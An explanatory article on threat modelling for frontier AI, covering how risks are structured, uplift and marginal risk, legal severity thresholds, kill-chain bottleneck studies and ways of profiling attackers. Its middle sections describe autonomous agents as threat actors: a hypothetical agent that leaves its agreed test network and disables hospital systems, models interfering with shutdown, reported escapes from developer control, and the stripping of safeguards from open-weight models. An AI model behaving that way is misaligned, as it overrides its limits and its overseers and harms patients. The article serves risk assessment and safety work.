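# Threat modelling for frontier AI: lone actors, terrorist groups, criminal groups, states and autonomous agents

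## What is a threat model for frontier AI?

A threat model for frontier AI is a structured account of who could cause severe harm with an AI system, by what steps and against what target, and what the system contributes. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers use threat models to decide which abilities to test for before releasing a model and which safeguards to build. Since 2025, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest developers to publish how they assess such risks.

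*Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey by the Frontier Model Forum, describes threat modelling as anticipating how various threat actors might use frontier AI to do harm and mapping the pathways to that harm. A threat actor is the person, group, government or, in some scenarios, AI system whose actions would cause the harm. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

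### The parts of a threat model

A complete threat model has six parts: the actor, the actor's intent, the actor's access to the AI model, the sequence of steps in the attack, the target and the harm.

The actor in this example is a group of five people who make their living by extortion. They can write ordinary software and have some money, but none of them can find a new flaw in a well-defended system. Their intent is to make money, so they avoid some acts that people who want deaths would welcome. Their access to the model is through a paid account with a commercial AI company, so the company can refuse their requests, monitor their use and close their account.

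The attack chain has five steps: get into a network, spread from the first computer to the ones that matter, lock the data, negotiate a ransom, and collect it without getting caught. The target is a group of hospitals. The harm is cancelled operations, diverted ambulances, perhaps some deaths, and a large bill for rebuilding the systems.

Now the analyst can ask what the AI model adds at each step. The gang could already write a plausible email, so a chatbot only makes that step less work. Spreading through the network is harder because it takes days of skilled work, during which the hospital's staff may notice. That step is the gang's bottleneck, the place where it is most likely to fail. A model that can do the skilled work removes this bottleneck. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, sets its "High" level for cyber capability at about this point,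 where a model removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets.

Small changes to the parts alter the whole analysis. If the gang drops its paid account and uses an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, there is no account to close and the developer cannot take the release back. If the five want to kill patients rather than make money, the last two steps of the chain disappear, and police lose the stage at which they often catch extortionists.

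### What a threat model is not

A risk taxonomy is a list of harms. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to show how the company meets new legal requirements, lists four: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. (A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.) The hospital case belongs under "cyber offence", but that label alone doesn't give enough detail to design a test or a safeguard.

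A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, for example by putting it on a practice network and counting the machines it reaches. The count means little until someone has named an actor who lacks that skill and needs it, so the threat model has to come before the test. OpenAI describes its evaluations as tests of the scenarios its threat modelling has identified. It also treats the results of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what users may later get out of the model.

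A risk estimate gives the probability and size of a harm. The hospital threat model could be correct in every part whether the yearly chance of such an attack were one in two or one in ten thousand. To count a danger as plausible, OpenAI requires only that its staff can identify a causal pathway to severe harm. Nuclear engineers can often estimate probabilities from records of how frequently components fail. The Frontier Model Forum observes that most estimates for frontier AI are qualitative, and that the numbers that do exist often come from consulting experts. A detailed threat model feels more likely than a vague one, even though each added step is another point where the attacker can fail.

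### Where the practice comes from

AI developers took threat modelling from two older fields, computer security and national-security planning. Security engineers ask what an attacker would want from a piece of software, where the attacker could get in, and which defences stand in the way. Tracing an attack step by step like this also works well for frontier AI. But in computer security the software is the target, while in most frontier AI scenarios it is the attacker's tool and the target is somewhere else. An important exception is the theft of a model's parameters from its developer, where the model itself is the target.

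Nuclear planners contributed the idea of defining the adversary in advance. The operator of a power station cannot prepare for every conceivable attacker, so a government authority describes the attacker that the station must be able to withstand. This description is called the design basis threat. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's glossary entry *Design-basis threat (DBT)* defines it by the adversary's type, composition and capabilities. The commission uses it to plan against sabotage and the theft of nuclear material. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's leaflet *Design Basis Threat*, using a design basis threat also helps make protection effective without overdesigning it.

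The IAEA's longer guide for governments, *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* (2021), sets out the procedure. Officials collect intelligence and past cases, discard what is not credible, and describe the remaining adversaries by motivation, intent and capabilities. Motivation is the reason they would act, such as money, politics, ideology, a grudge or coercion. Intent is what they would try to do, such as stealing material or sabotaging a plant. Capabilities include their numbers, organisation, weapons and computer tools, and any help from an insider. Operators of higher-risk sites then write attack scenarios for their own facilities and design defences against them. Officials revise the description on a regular cycle, or sooner if the threat changes.

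Some adversaries are too strong for any operator to face alone. Under the IAEA guide, threats "beyond the design basis" are left to the state, which must plan for them with the operator's help. Frontier AI has no settled division of responsibility between developers and states. Developers write their own threat models, and at OpenAI a group of company leaders reviews and approves them. Developers also have many more pairs of adversary and target to consider, because millions of people can use a general-purpose model for almost anything, while a power station has one site and one purpose.

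The industry's closest equivalent to a design basis is the frontier safety framework, a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. The Frontier Model Forum dates the first frameworks to late 2023, when Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs. More than a dozen companies have since published their own, after making commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Under the frameworks' "if-then" rules, a developer adds safeguards or holds a model back if the model reaches a stated level of capability.

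### Uplift and marginal risk

Uplift is the increase in an actor's chance of success, speed or scale from using an AI system. It depends on the actor as much as on the model. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the extortion gang has a 0.8 chance of getting through each of four steps and a 0.1 chance at the network step, where each chance is conditional on success in the earlier steps. The gang's overall chance is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1, or about 4%. If an AI model makes one of the easy steps certain, the overall chance rises to about 5%. If it instead raises the chance at the network step from 0.1 to 0.5, the overall chance rises to about 20%. An expert crew that already had a 0.9 chance at the network step would gain very little from the same model.

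Whether a model provides uplift depends on the baseline used for comparison. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI asks whether a model gives a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. Because that baseline predates ChatGPT and its rivals, a new model's help still counts even if older models offer the same help.

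Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what is already possible with the internet, experts and other models. It can be close to zero even when uplift is large. If the gang already has a free open-weight model that does the network step well, a commercial model with the same skill adds almost no risk, even though it gives the gang a big advantage over working without AI.

Both baselines have drawbacks, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges. A developer that holds to a fixed historical standard may fall behind competitors with looser safeguards. A developer that compares its model only with what is already on the market invites "risk creep", in which each company releases a model slightly more dangerous than the last and can truthfully call its own addition small, while the total danger keeps growing. The fixed baseline seems better for judging how much danger AI has added altogether,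 and the moving baseline is better for judging whether a particular release changes anything.

California's legislators wrote a version of the marginal test into law. Under the statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a risk does not count as catastrophic if it arises from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore claim the exemption for information found in a textbook, but not for information available only from a rival's chatbot. Because the exemption covers information, it would not obviously apply to a model that carries out the harmful work itself.

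### How severe is "severe"?

Threat modellers plan for the worst harms from AI and leave the rest to others, so they need a threshold for severity. California's law, as reproduced in AGORA, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An earlier draft set the number of people at 100, according to a California State Assembly analysis. New York's RAISE Act originally required 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The amended act uses the same definition as California's, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More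 Closely with California*. Illinois has adopted a virtually identical definition. Its law and New York's amended act both take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

Companies and governments elsewhere have set much higher thresholds for harm. The table compares the state laws with OpenAI's definition of severe harm and the British government's definition of a catastrophic event, which the Frontier Model Forum cites.

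| Source of the figure | People | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| California, Illinois and amended New York laws | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
| UK National Risk Register | More than 1,000 killed | Tens of billions of pounds |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |

The gap changes which actors belong in the analysis. A capable criminal gang might seriously injure more than 50 people by disabling several hospitals at once, but hardly any gang could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The state laws also have tests besides the number of casualties. California's definition covers only three routes to the harm: expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and a model's escape from the control of its developer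 or user. On a plain reading, a hospital attack in which the gang directs every step falls outside all three, regardless of how many patients die.

Congress had passed no federal AI law by October 2026, but news reports that month, including CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, described a draft federal bill from Anthropic that used the figures of 50 people and $1 billion. No incident that the leading laboratories have disclosed has come near these figures. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a note by the law firm Baker Botts, finds no damage above $1 billion and no widespread deaths. Threat models at this level of harm describe events that have not happened, and most of the evidence for them is indirect.

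### Five kinds of actor

A lone actor is one person, or a few people working together, without an organisation's money, staff or equipment. A terrorist group is an organisation that attacks civilians for political or religious ends. A criminal group works for profit and usually wants to keep operating. A state can draw on laboratories, intelligence services and armed forces, and its own police are not a threat to it. An autonomous agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps with tools and little human direction.

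When lone actors, terrorists, criminals or states misuse a model, people have the harmful purpose and the model supplies some of the ability. With an autonomous agent, the model itself is the threat actor. The danger is then loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside anyone's control and regaining control is hard or impossible. California's legislators meant both kinds of threat by "malicious uses and malfunctions". OpenAI has separate safeguards against malicious users and against a misaligned model, meaning one whose behaviour departs from what its developers intended. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) extended its framework to cover models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct, modify or shut them down.

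The six parts of a threat model still apply to an agent, but some change meaning. Suppose a company tells an agent to test its defences, and the agent goes beyond the agreed network and disables a hospital's computers. Nobody wanted a ransom, so instead of intent the analyst has to ask about propensity, which is how likely the system is to act harmfully when it can. Access means the tools, passwords and permissions that the company gave the agent. Closing a user's account doesn't address the cause, because no user asked for anything harmful. The useful defences are tight permissions, monitoring and a reliable way to stop the system.

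In June 2025 the Frontier Model Forum called risks of this kind entirely novel, unlike those from weapons and cyberattacks, which have precedents. But by October 2026 CNA was reporting security incidents in which AI agents had escaped their developers' control.

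## How is a threat model built?

Analysts usually build a threat model by starting with the harm and working back to the AI system. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) sets out the components of a threat model for cyberattacks, and much the same procedure works for weapons. The analyst chooses a severe outcome, states what the attacker has and lacks, breaks the attack into steps, and identifies the steps that would stop the attacker. The analyst then considers how AI changes those steps, tests for that change, and revises the model as evidence arrives. Many developers describe some version of this procedure in their safety frameworks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), though they differ in how often they test and where they set their thresholds.

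### The outcome and the assumptions

Starting from the worst outcomes keeps the analysis focused on serious harms. The Frontier Model Forum suggests identifying these outcomes by studying past disasters, surveying specialists and holding workshops for AI researchers and security experts. Its examples of past disasters are the Morris Worm, which disabled a large part of the early internet in 1988, and NotPetya, malicious software that spread through companies around the world in 2017. The analyst then writes a scenario for each outcome, specifying the actor, the weakness exploited, the techniques, the stages and the likely damage.

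The analyst next makes assumptions about what skills, tools and money the attack requires, how much of each the actor has, and which targets and intentions are in scope. These assumptions can determine the result before any testing starts. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) notes that all current thresholds in biology concern help that closes the gap between people with little scientific training and specialists. An analyst who assumes a novice will probably conclude that laboratory skill is the obstacle. If the actor is a trained microbiologist, the obstacle is more likely to be getting materials or working unnoticed, which a test of laboratory advice would miss. Writing the assumptions down at least allows critics to challenge them.

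### Breaking the attack into steps

For cyberattacks, the usual starting point is the Cyber Kill Chain of the defence company Lockheed Martin. It has seven stages:

1. Reconnaissance: the attacker studies the target.
2. Weaponization: the attacker prepares the malicious software.
3. Delivery: the software reaches the victim.
4. Exploitation: the attacker uses a flaw to run it.
5. Installation: the attacker gains a lasting foothold.
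6. Command and control: the attacker directs the software from outside.
7. Actions on objectives: the attacker does what he came for, such as stealing or locking data.

Defenders like the chain because breaking it at any stage can stop the attack. But it describes the break-in in much more detail than what follows. For the gang that extorts money from hospitals, six of the seven stages mostly describe the first step, getting into the network. Locking the data belongs to the seventh stage. Negotiating and collecting the ransom hardly fit the chain, so an analyst of ransom attacks has to add those steps.

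MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains a catalogue of attackers' behaviour called ATT&CK. It sorts this behaviour into tactics, which are goals such as gaining initial access, and techniques, which are methods for reaching them, such as sending an email with a malicious attachment. The entries come from attacks that investigators have observed, so the catalogue is far more concrete than the kill chain. However, a technique that becomes practical only with AI can't be added until an attacker has used it and someone has detected it. The kill chain can cover such a technique from the start, because its stages describe what an attacker must achieve without specifying the method. Analysts therefore often use both, taking the order of stages from the kill chain and the known methods from ATT&CK.

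The biological chain runs from planning through acquisition and production to release. Public versions tend to give little more than these stage names, since a detailed version would help an attacker. Unlike the cyber chain, the biological chain requires someone to do physical work. An AI agent could in principle carry out most of the cyber chain by itself, but at the production stage of a biological attack a chatbot can only advise a person in a laboratory. The path can also branch, because an actor who steals a finished weapon skips production. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) therefore treats help with building a weapon and help with stealing one as capabilities to test separately.

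### Finding the bottleneck

After laying out the steps, the analyst looks for those that would stop this particular actor and asks how AI would change them. The most thorough public attempt to do this for cyberattacks is from Google DeepMind. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) argues that the main danger is a collapse in the cost of stages that used to demand months of work or rare expertise. It proposes tracking the cost of a basket of typical attacks, an idea borrowed from the way statisticians measure inflation by tracking the price of a fixed basket of goods.

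To choose the types of attack, they analysed more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's threat intelligence staff had catalogued, along with records of past breaches. They settled on seven types that were common, damaging and likely to benefit from AI, including phishing, malware and attacks through flaws still unknown to the software's maker. An important part of the evidence was the use of Google's own Gemini models by known hacking groups from more than 20 countries. That evidence would not include groups that Google had not identified or that ran an open-weight model on their own computers.

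The researchers then estimated which phases of an attack require the most resources. They picked 13 major attacks since 2010, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and the SolarWinds espionage campaign, and recruited ten offensive security specialists from Google. Each specialist took two of the attacks and estimated how many days of work and how much money it would take to repeat each phase without AI, assuming an attacker with the skill of a median cyber expert at Google. A second expert reviewed or separately estimated every case. The researchers priced labour at $500,000 a year and defined a bottleneck as any phase that took at least a tenth of the total resources. The table gives their results.

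| Stage | Average share of total cost | Cases in which it was a bottleneck (of 13) |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 35.9% | 9 |
| Reconnaissance | 19.2% | 7 |
| Actions on objectives | 17.6% | 5 |
| Exploitation | 9.8% | 4 |
| Delivery | 8.3% | 4 |
| Command and control | 6.4% | 3 |
| Installation | 3.2% | 2 |

With only thirteen cases, a single one can change an average substantially. The average cost of the "actions on objectives" stage is $525,000 with SolarWinds and $16,500 without it. The prominence of weaponization and reconnaissance seems more reliable, because it recurs in more than half the cases.

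How much AI saves an attacker depends heavily on which stage of the attack it helps with. If an attack costs $100,000, divided as in the table, an AI model that makes installation free saves the attacker about $3,200, while one that halves the cost of weaponization saves about $18,000, more than five times as much. Even if weaponization became entirely free, the attack would still cost about $64,000, and reconnaissance would become the largest expense, at roughly 30% of the remaining cost.

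But costs can understate what a weaker attacker gains. The Google specialists assumed a professional who can complete every stage at some price. If a gang cannot do weaponization at any price, the same AI model makes a previously impossible attack possible, which helps it much more than cutting the cost by a third. The costs of the stages add up, but their chances of success multiply, so an attacker who is likely to fail at one stage is likely to fail overall. Cost is therefore a reasonable measure of a bottleneck for skilled attackers, but the chance of failure is a better measure for novices.

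### From the bottleneck to a test

Once the analyst has identified a bottleneck, the developer can test whether a model removes it. If experts believe that novices would fail in the laboratory, the developer can test whether the model lets novices carry out laboratory procedures. If novices with the model still perform well below expert level, developers can take that as evidence that the bottleneck remains, according to the Frontier Model Forum. This reasoning assumes that people well below expert level pose little danger.

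The test also has to give the model the same help that the actor would. A low-skilled attacker would use common tools and tricks that circulate online, whereas a sophisticated one might have the resources to remove the model's safety restrictions. In addition, a refusal doesn't show whether the model is capable of the task. For these reasons, some developers keep versions of their models that rarely refuse and use them only for testing.

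Rodriguez and colleagues tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 hacking exercises aimed at the bottlenecks they had identified. The security company Pattern Labs supplied the exercises and had never published them, so the model could not have learned the answers in training. The model solved 11 of the 50, including only one of the 12 hardest. Its success rate was 40% on avoiding detection and identification, 30% on writing malware, 11% on gathering information and 6% on exploiting flaws. The researchers concluded that AI at that point mainly helped attackers work faster and on a larger scale, without giving them breakthrough abilities.

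That conclusion describes a small model from early 2025 and is no guide to the models of late 2026. The method remains more useful. It showed that evaluators were giving most of their attention to exploitation, where this model was weakest, and much less to evasion, where it was strongest. The researchers want a "cost differential score", the amount by which a model reduces the cost of an attack, but the exercises produced success rates, and converting those into the score still takes judgement.

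Test results also help the developer decide where to put safeguards. If a model helps most with one stage, the developer can train it to refuse requests related to that stage, or monitor users' accounts for signs of them. The developer also has to revise the threat model as the evidence changes. The Frontier Model Forum wants developers to use incident reports, threat intelligence and new research to update the assumptions as well as the list of techniques. Some new abilities call for a fresh assessment whatever the model's general scores. Being able to guide laboratory work in a new way, for example, could matter more than being able to read longer documents.

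### Environment, source and capability

The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, arranges the same material by the conditions for harm in its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). It developed this scheme with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. The scheme has three dimensions. The deployment environment is the setting in which the model runs, including its users, its tools and any oversight. The threat source is whatever could set off the harm. The enabling capability is the ability that makes the scenario possible.

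In the hospital case, the threat source is the gang and the enabling capability is skill at spreading through a network. The environment changes if the gang switches from a commercial account to a model running on its own computers. A threat source can also be a human mistake or a misaligned model, so the scheme covers autonomous agents without modification.

Analysts combine the dimensions to describe "red lines", which are unacceptable outcomes, and "yellow lines", which are threat scenarios that could lead to those outcomes and serve as early warnings. In July 2025 the laboratory assessed 18 models this way across seven areas, including cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, and self-replication. No model crossed a red line. For biological and chemical risks, the laboratory could not rule out that most of the models had crossed the yellow line, and it wrote that firmer claims would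 need detailed threat modelling. A February 2026 update, also titled *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), added 17 harder cyberattack scenarios.

An analyst knows from the scheme's three dimensions which facts to collect, but as that biological result shows, somebody still has to lay out the steps of the attack and find the bottleneck. The scheme's strength is its attention to the environment. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) observes that developers are less systematic about deployment context as a source of risk.

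*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) has since adapted the scheme to models that anyone can download. Because the developer cannot control what happens after release, the framework assesses capability by what a well-resourced actor could extract from the model with further training. It also adds a fourth dimension, societal resilience, which includes checks by companies that make DNA to order. A release becomes unacceptable when the other three dimensions together exceed society's ability to absorb the harm. The framework offers no formula for that comparison and recommends a holistic judgement, so two careful analysts could reach opposite verdicts on the same release.

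### Where the method can fail

A threat model covers only the paths to harm that somebody has thought of. The Frontier Model Forum gives an example from biology, where experts agree that coming up with a new kind of threat is one bottleneck. An AI model could fail every test of that ability and still help an attacker in a way that nobody tested. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises OpenAI's framework for having no procedure for finding new kinds of risk before a model's release, and recommends adding one with a stated method and the necessary experts.

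It makes sense for developers to search deliberately for paths to harm they haven't anticipated, and other industries have long used structured techniques for this. Developers can also compare a new model with an existing one, which doesn't require imagining any path. If the new model is less capable in every area than one already judged safe without safeguards, it probably doesn't open a dangerous path, known or unknown. Developers can't use this argument for the most capable model in the world, which is the most likely to open a new path.

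Secrecy is a harder problem. Rodriguez and colleagues relied on unpublished exercises, company records of breaches and Google's own experts. Each choice is defensible, but together they prevent outsiders from repeating the analysis. The problem is worse for biological weapons, because an attacker could use an accurate ranking of the bottlenecks to decide which problems to solve first.

The usual answer is to publish the general structure and let vetted outsiders examine the rest. Tse and colleagues call for third-party audits of models more capable than the best closed ones. They cite Z.AI, a Chinese developer that co-authored their framework and let vetted security partners examine its GLM-5.3 model before publishing the weights. This helps, but the public still has to trust a developer that picks its own reviewers. Developers could also publish more than they do without helping attackers.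 For instance, they could disclose that they assume an attacker is a novice, which is often the main point of disagreement.

The last weakness is that analysts often treat the steps as independent when they aren't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI model gives gangs a one-in-two chance of entering a network and a one-in-two chance of spreading through it. Multiplying the two gives one in four. But the gangs that direct the model well at the first step may also direct it well at the second, which would bring the chance of doing both closer to one in two. Multiplying can also overstate the chance, for example when a clumsy entry alerts the defenders and makes spreading harder.

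Actors can also combine AI models or rely on other actors' work. The Frontier Model Forum warns that an attacker might take ideas from one model and practical instructions from another, getting past bottlenecks that neither model removes alone. Tse and colleagues describe how a professional team can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model and republish it. Ordinary users can then download a version they could not have made themselves, so removing the safeguards is no longer a bottleneck for anyone.

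It is best to test long stretches of the attack chain at once, because the result then includes any connections between the steps and nobody has to guess the bottleneck in advance. In a threat simulation, novices attempt a sequence of steps with or without access to the model, and evaluators measure how much the model raises their success rate. However, simulations are expensive and need enough participants to detect a real difference. Those involving dangerous weapons must also stop well short of making or using them, and people who volunteer for a study may differ considerably from people who would attempt an attack.

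## How are threat actors described and ranked?

A threat modeller can identify an actor by a label, such as "terrorist" or "state", or by a profile, which describes the actor's skill, knowledge, organisation, equipment, money and time. The label is quicker, but it covers actors with very little in common. For example, "terrorist" fits both the person who stabbed the British politician Stephen Timms in 2010 and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. The attacker spent at most $75 on the stabbing, while the cult spent about $69 million on its programme to make the nerve agent sarin (Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*; both figures in 2026 dollars).

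A threat actor's label usually gives a developer some idea of motive, but not of what to test. In a survey of twelve developers' policies, Zhang found terms such as "low-skilled" and "well-resourced" with no further explanation. Two companies could use the same term and test for quite different people without noticing.

Computer security has a partial solution in STIX, a standard language that organisations use to exchange intelligence about cyberattacks. Its current text is OASIS's *STIX Version 2.1 Errata 01* (2025). STIX stores an actor's label separately from the rest of the description. According to Zhang, it has twelve types of actor, including "criminal", "hacker" and "terrorist", seven roles, such as "sponsor" and "malware author", and seven levels of sophistication, from "none" to "strategic". It also has separate vocabularies for motivation and resources. An analyst can therefore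 record a criminal of any skill, or a sponsor who pays for attacks and writes no code. However, STIX is meant for sharing information about attackers, and a sophistication level such as "advanced" doesn't specify how many people, dollars or weeks a tester should assume.

### RAND's five levels

RAND, an American research organisation, supplied those quantities in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report led by Sella Nevo. The report covers only the theft of a model's weights, or parameters. It defines five levels of "operational capacity", or OC. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report on protecting the know-how behind AI models, still uses these levels.

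| Level | People | Time | Budget | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Famous criminal hacking groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees |
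| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Many leading state-sponsored groups |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states care about most |

The levels rank operations, so the same actor can appear at several of them. Experienced hackers are at OC1 when they send out attacks with no particular target. The most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but they reserve OC5 operations for a handful of priorities. A developer worried about theft by a particular state therefore has to ask how badly that state wants the model.

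Each level includes all the capacities of the levels below it. RAND chose a single scale because it wanted to match each level of attacker with a level of security. The drawback of a single scale is clearest at OC3, which contains both a team of ten outside professionals and a lone researcher who already has access to the company's systems. These attackers work in very different ways, but RAND groups them because defending against either takes a comparable investment.

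The budgets are best read as orders of magnitude. Google's researchers priced labour at $500,000 per person per year in their study of attack costs. At that rate, OC4's 100 people would cost $50 million, five times the budget for that level. RAND also notes that states reuse tools and infrastructure, so one more operation costs them much less than the first.

Even a weak attacker can succeed against a poorly defended target. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked experts to judge 44 ways of stealing AI know-how. The experts considered several feasible even for attackers at OC1, such as exploiting exposed passwords or badly configured systems, because these attacks rely mainly on the defender's mistakes.

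The scale also works much better for theft than for weapons. Its lower levels are based on skill in information security and equipment for cyberattacks, so a skilled microbiologist with a grudge and a private laboratory would rank at or below OC1. That rank would understate the biological danger.

### Zhang's six attributes

Zhang replaces the single scale with six separate ones, which should work for both cyberattacks and CBRN weapons. Zhang's taxonomy began as a master's capstone at Tsinghua University in Beijing, submitted in June 2026, and hasn't had the years of use that STIX has. But it is more complete than most of what companies publish, and it draws on research into terrorism, biosecurity and computer security, including RAND's levels.

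| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (skill with AI models) | Types prompts into existing products | Makes breakthroughs in what AI can do |
| Prior domain knowledge (for example, of biology or hacking) | None | Intuitive mastery |
| Organisational capacity | One to four people who share all the work | An institution of 100 or more that keeps its knowledge when people leave |
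| Operational infrastructure | Things anyone can buy or download | Large dedicated facilities |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
| Time horizon | Under a day | Over six months |

Operational infrastructure has four tiers, and each of the other attributes has five. The boundaries between the money tiers are $1,000, $50,000, $1 million and $10 million. The boundaries between the time tiers are a day, a week, a month and six months.

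The evidence behind the tiers is uneven. For funding, Zhang relies mainly on a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. The attacks of September 11, 2001 cost roughly $900,000 in 2026 dollars, which puts them in the middle tier. The top tier is based on very few cases, and Zhang calls it preliminary.

The time tiers combine two different measurements. For physical attacks, Zhang uses the planning time of American terrorist plots, which was available for only 272 of 1,360 cases. For cyberattacks, Zhang uses the number of days an intruder spends inside a network before someone notices, which had a median of 14 in 2025. Hackers who spend two weeks inside a network may have prepared for months beforehand, so the same tier can mean different amounts of patience for physical attacks and cyberattacks. Zhang acknowledges the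 mismatch and treats both figures as rough proxies.

With six scales, many pairs of actors cannot be ranked overall. One actor is clearly more capable than another only if it rates at least as high on every scale and higher on at least one. Zhang compares a radicalised microbiology graduate student working alone with a criminal group of five hackers. The student rates higher on knowledge and time but lower on the other four scales.

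The two profiles also need different tests. For the student, Zhang would recruit people with expertise in biology and measure whether the model helps them plan. For the hackers, the useful test measures whether the model speeds up research on a target over several sessions. A developer that called both "moderately capable" would probably run the same test for each.

The tiers combine into 12,500 possible profiles, so a developer has to choose a few and justify the choice. Zhang wants developers to do this before testing, as medical researchers register their analysis before a trial. Otherwise a company could decide which attackers the test was meant to cover after seeing the results. Zhang also warns against evaluators each choosing their own attributes. Six agencies that rate companies on environmental and social conduct produced scores with correlations as low as 0.38, partly because they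 were measuring different things.

A shared taxonomy doesn't remove this problem entirely, because people still have to assign the tiers. Zhang describes the student as having little experience with AI beyond consumer products, which matches the lowest tier of technical sophistication, but assigns the second tier, which is for people who run their own models. Zhang also places the hackers in the tier for actors who control their own infrastructure, although they rent theirs. Analysts could reduce such slips by writing a short reason for each tier they assign. They could also have several people classify the same actor independently and check how often they agree.

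Some schemes cover a single field, such as the one that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, developed in 2024 for the misuse of AI in biology. As Zhang summarises it, the scheme separates individuals from groups and grades each on AI research, training foundation models, customising models and biological research. Three of these four are AI skills, so the scheme is better suited to identifying who could adapt a model for biological work than who could afford a laboratory or spend a year working in one.

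### Two illustrative profiles

The following profiles are invented examples that use Zhang's tiers. The first is a cell of three extremists, one of whom has a science degree. The second is the gang of five that extorts money from hospitals.

| Attribute | Extremist cell | Ransomware gang |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Basic: uses ordinary chatbots | Advanced: connects models to other software |
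| Prior domain knowledge | Aware: knows the concepts and can follow a protocol | Educated: can plan an intrusion but struggles when it goes wrong |
| Organisational capacity | Siloed: three people do everything | Group: five people with an informal leader |
| Operational infrastructure | General: whatever is on public sale | Privileged: rented servers that the owner can shut off |
| Financial capacity | Low: $1,000 to $50,000 | Moderate: $50,000 to $1 million |
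| Time horizon | Enduring: more than six months | Deliberate: a week to a month for each victim |

The gang ranks higher on everything except time. On RAND's scale, it would fall between OC2 and OC3, while the cell would be at OC1 at best. The gang is the greater worry for ransom attacks, but the cell is probably the greater worry for attacks meant to kill large numbers of people, because it wants to carry one out and the gang doesn't. An analyst who looked only at capacity would worry more about the gang in both cases.

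### Adding intent

Zhang aims to measure only the capacities that help an adversary cause harm with AI. Security planners, such as those at the IAEA, usually want to assess motivation and intent as well. A Canadian military volume, CANSOFCOM (2024), says that threats must be assessed against "intent, opportunity and capability".

Threat models can reasonably leave out intent for novices, but this works poorly for the most capable actors. An open-weight model can reach so many novices that its developer can safely assume at least one wants to do harm, and ask only what that person could achieve. But only a few states could run an OC5 operation, and whether any of them would release a dangerous pathogen depends heavily on its government's aims and fear of retaliation.

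Analysts can add intent by extending the profile with three questions:

- What does the actor want to achieve?
- Is it willing to kill, and on what scale?
- What does it stand to lose if others identify it?

The cell's purpose is to kill, and its members may not expect to survive. The gang wants money, and deaths would bring much more attention from the police. The answers also depend on the kind of harm. A state might never consider a biological attack, because it fears the consequences, but still steal AI models whenever it can.

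Intent is harder to establish than capacity. An analyst can infer it from an actor's statements, its past attacks and the attacks it could have carried out but didn't. An older version of STIX from OASIS describes an actor's "presumed intent" alongside its observed behaviour. Intent can also change quickly when a group gets a new leader or a state goes to war.

These answers are best kept separate from the tiers for capacity. RAND partly combines the two when it scores how feasible each method of theft is at each level, because its scores reflect both whether attackers could use a method and whether they would be willing to, given the costs and risks. A low score could therefore mean that attackers lack the skill or that they consider the method too dangerous. An AI model might supply the skill without making the method less dangerous, so a reader who wants to predict AI's effect needs to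 know which obstacle the score reflects.

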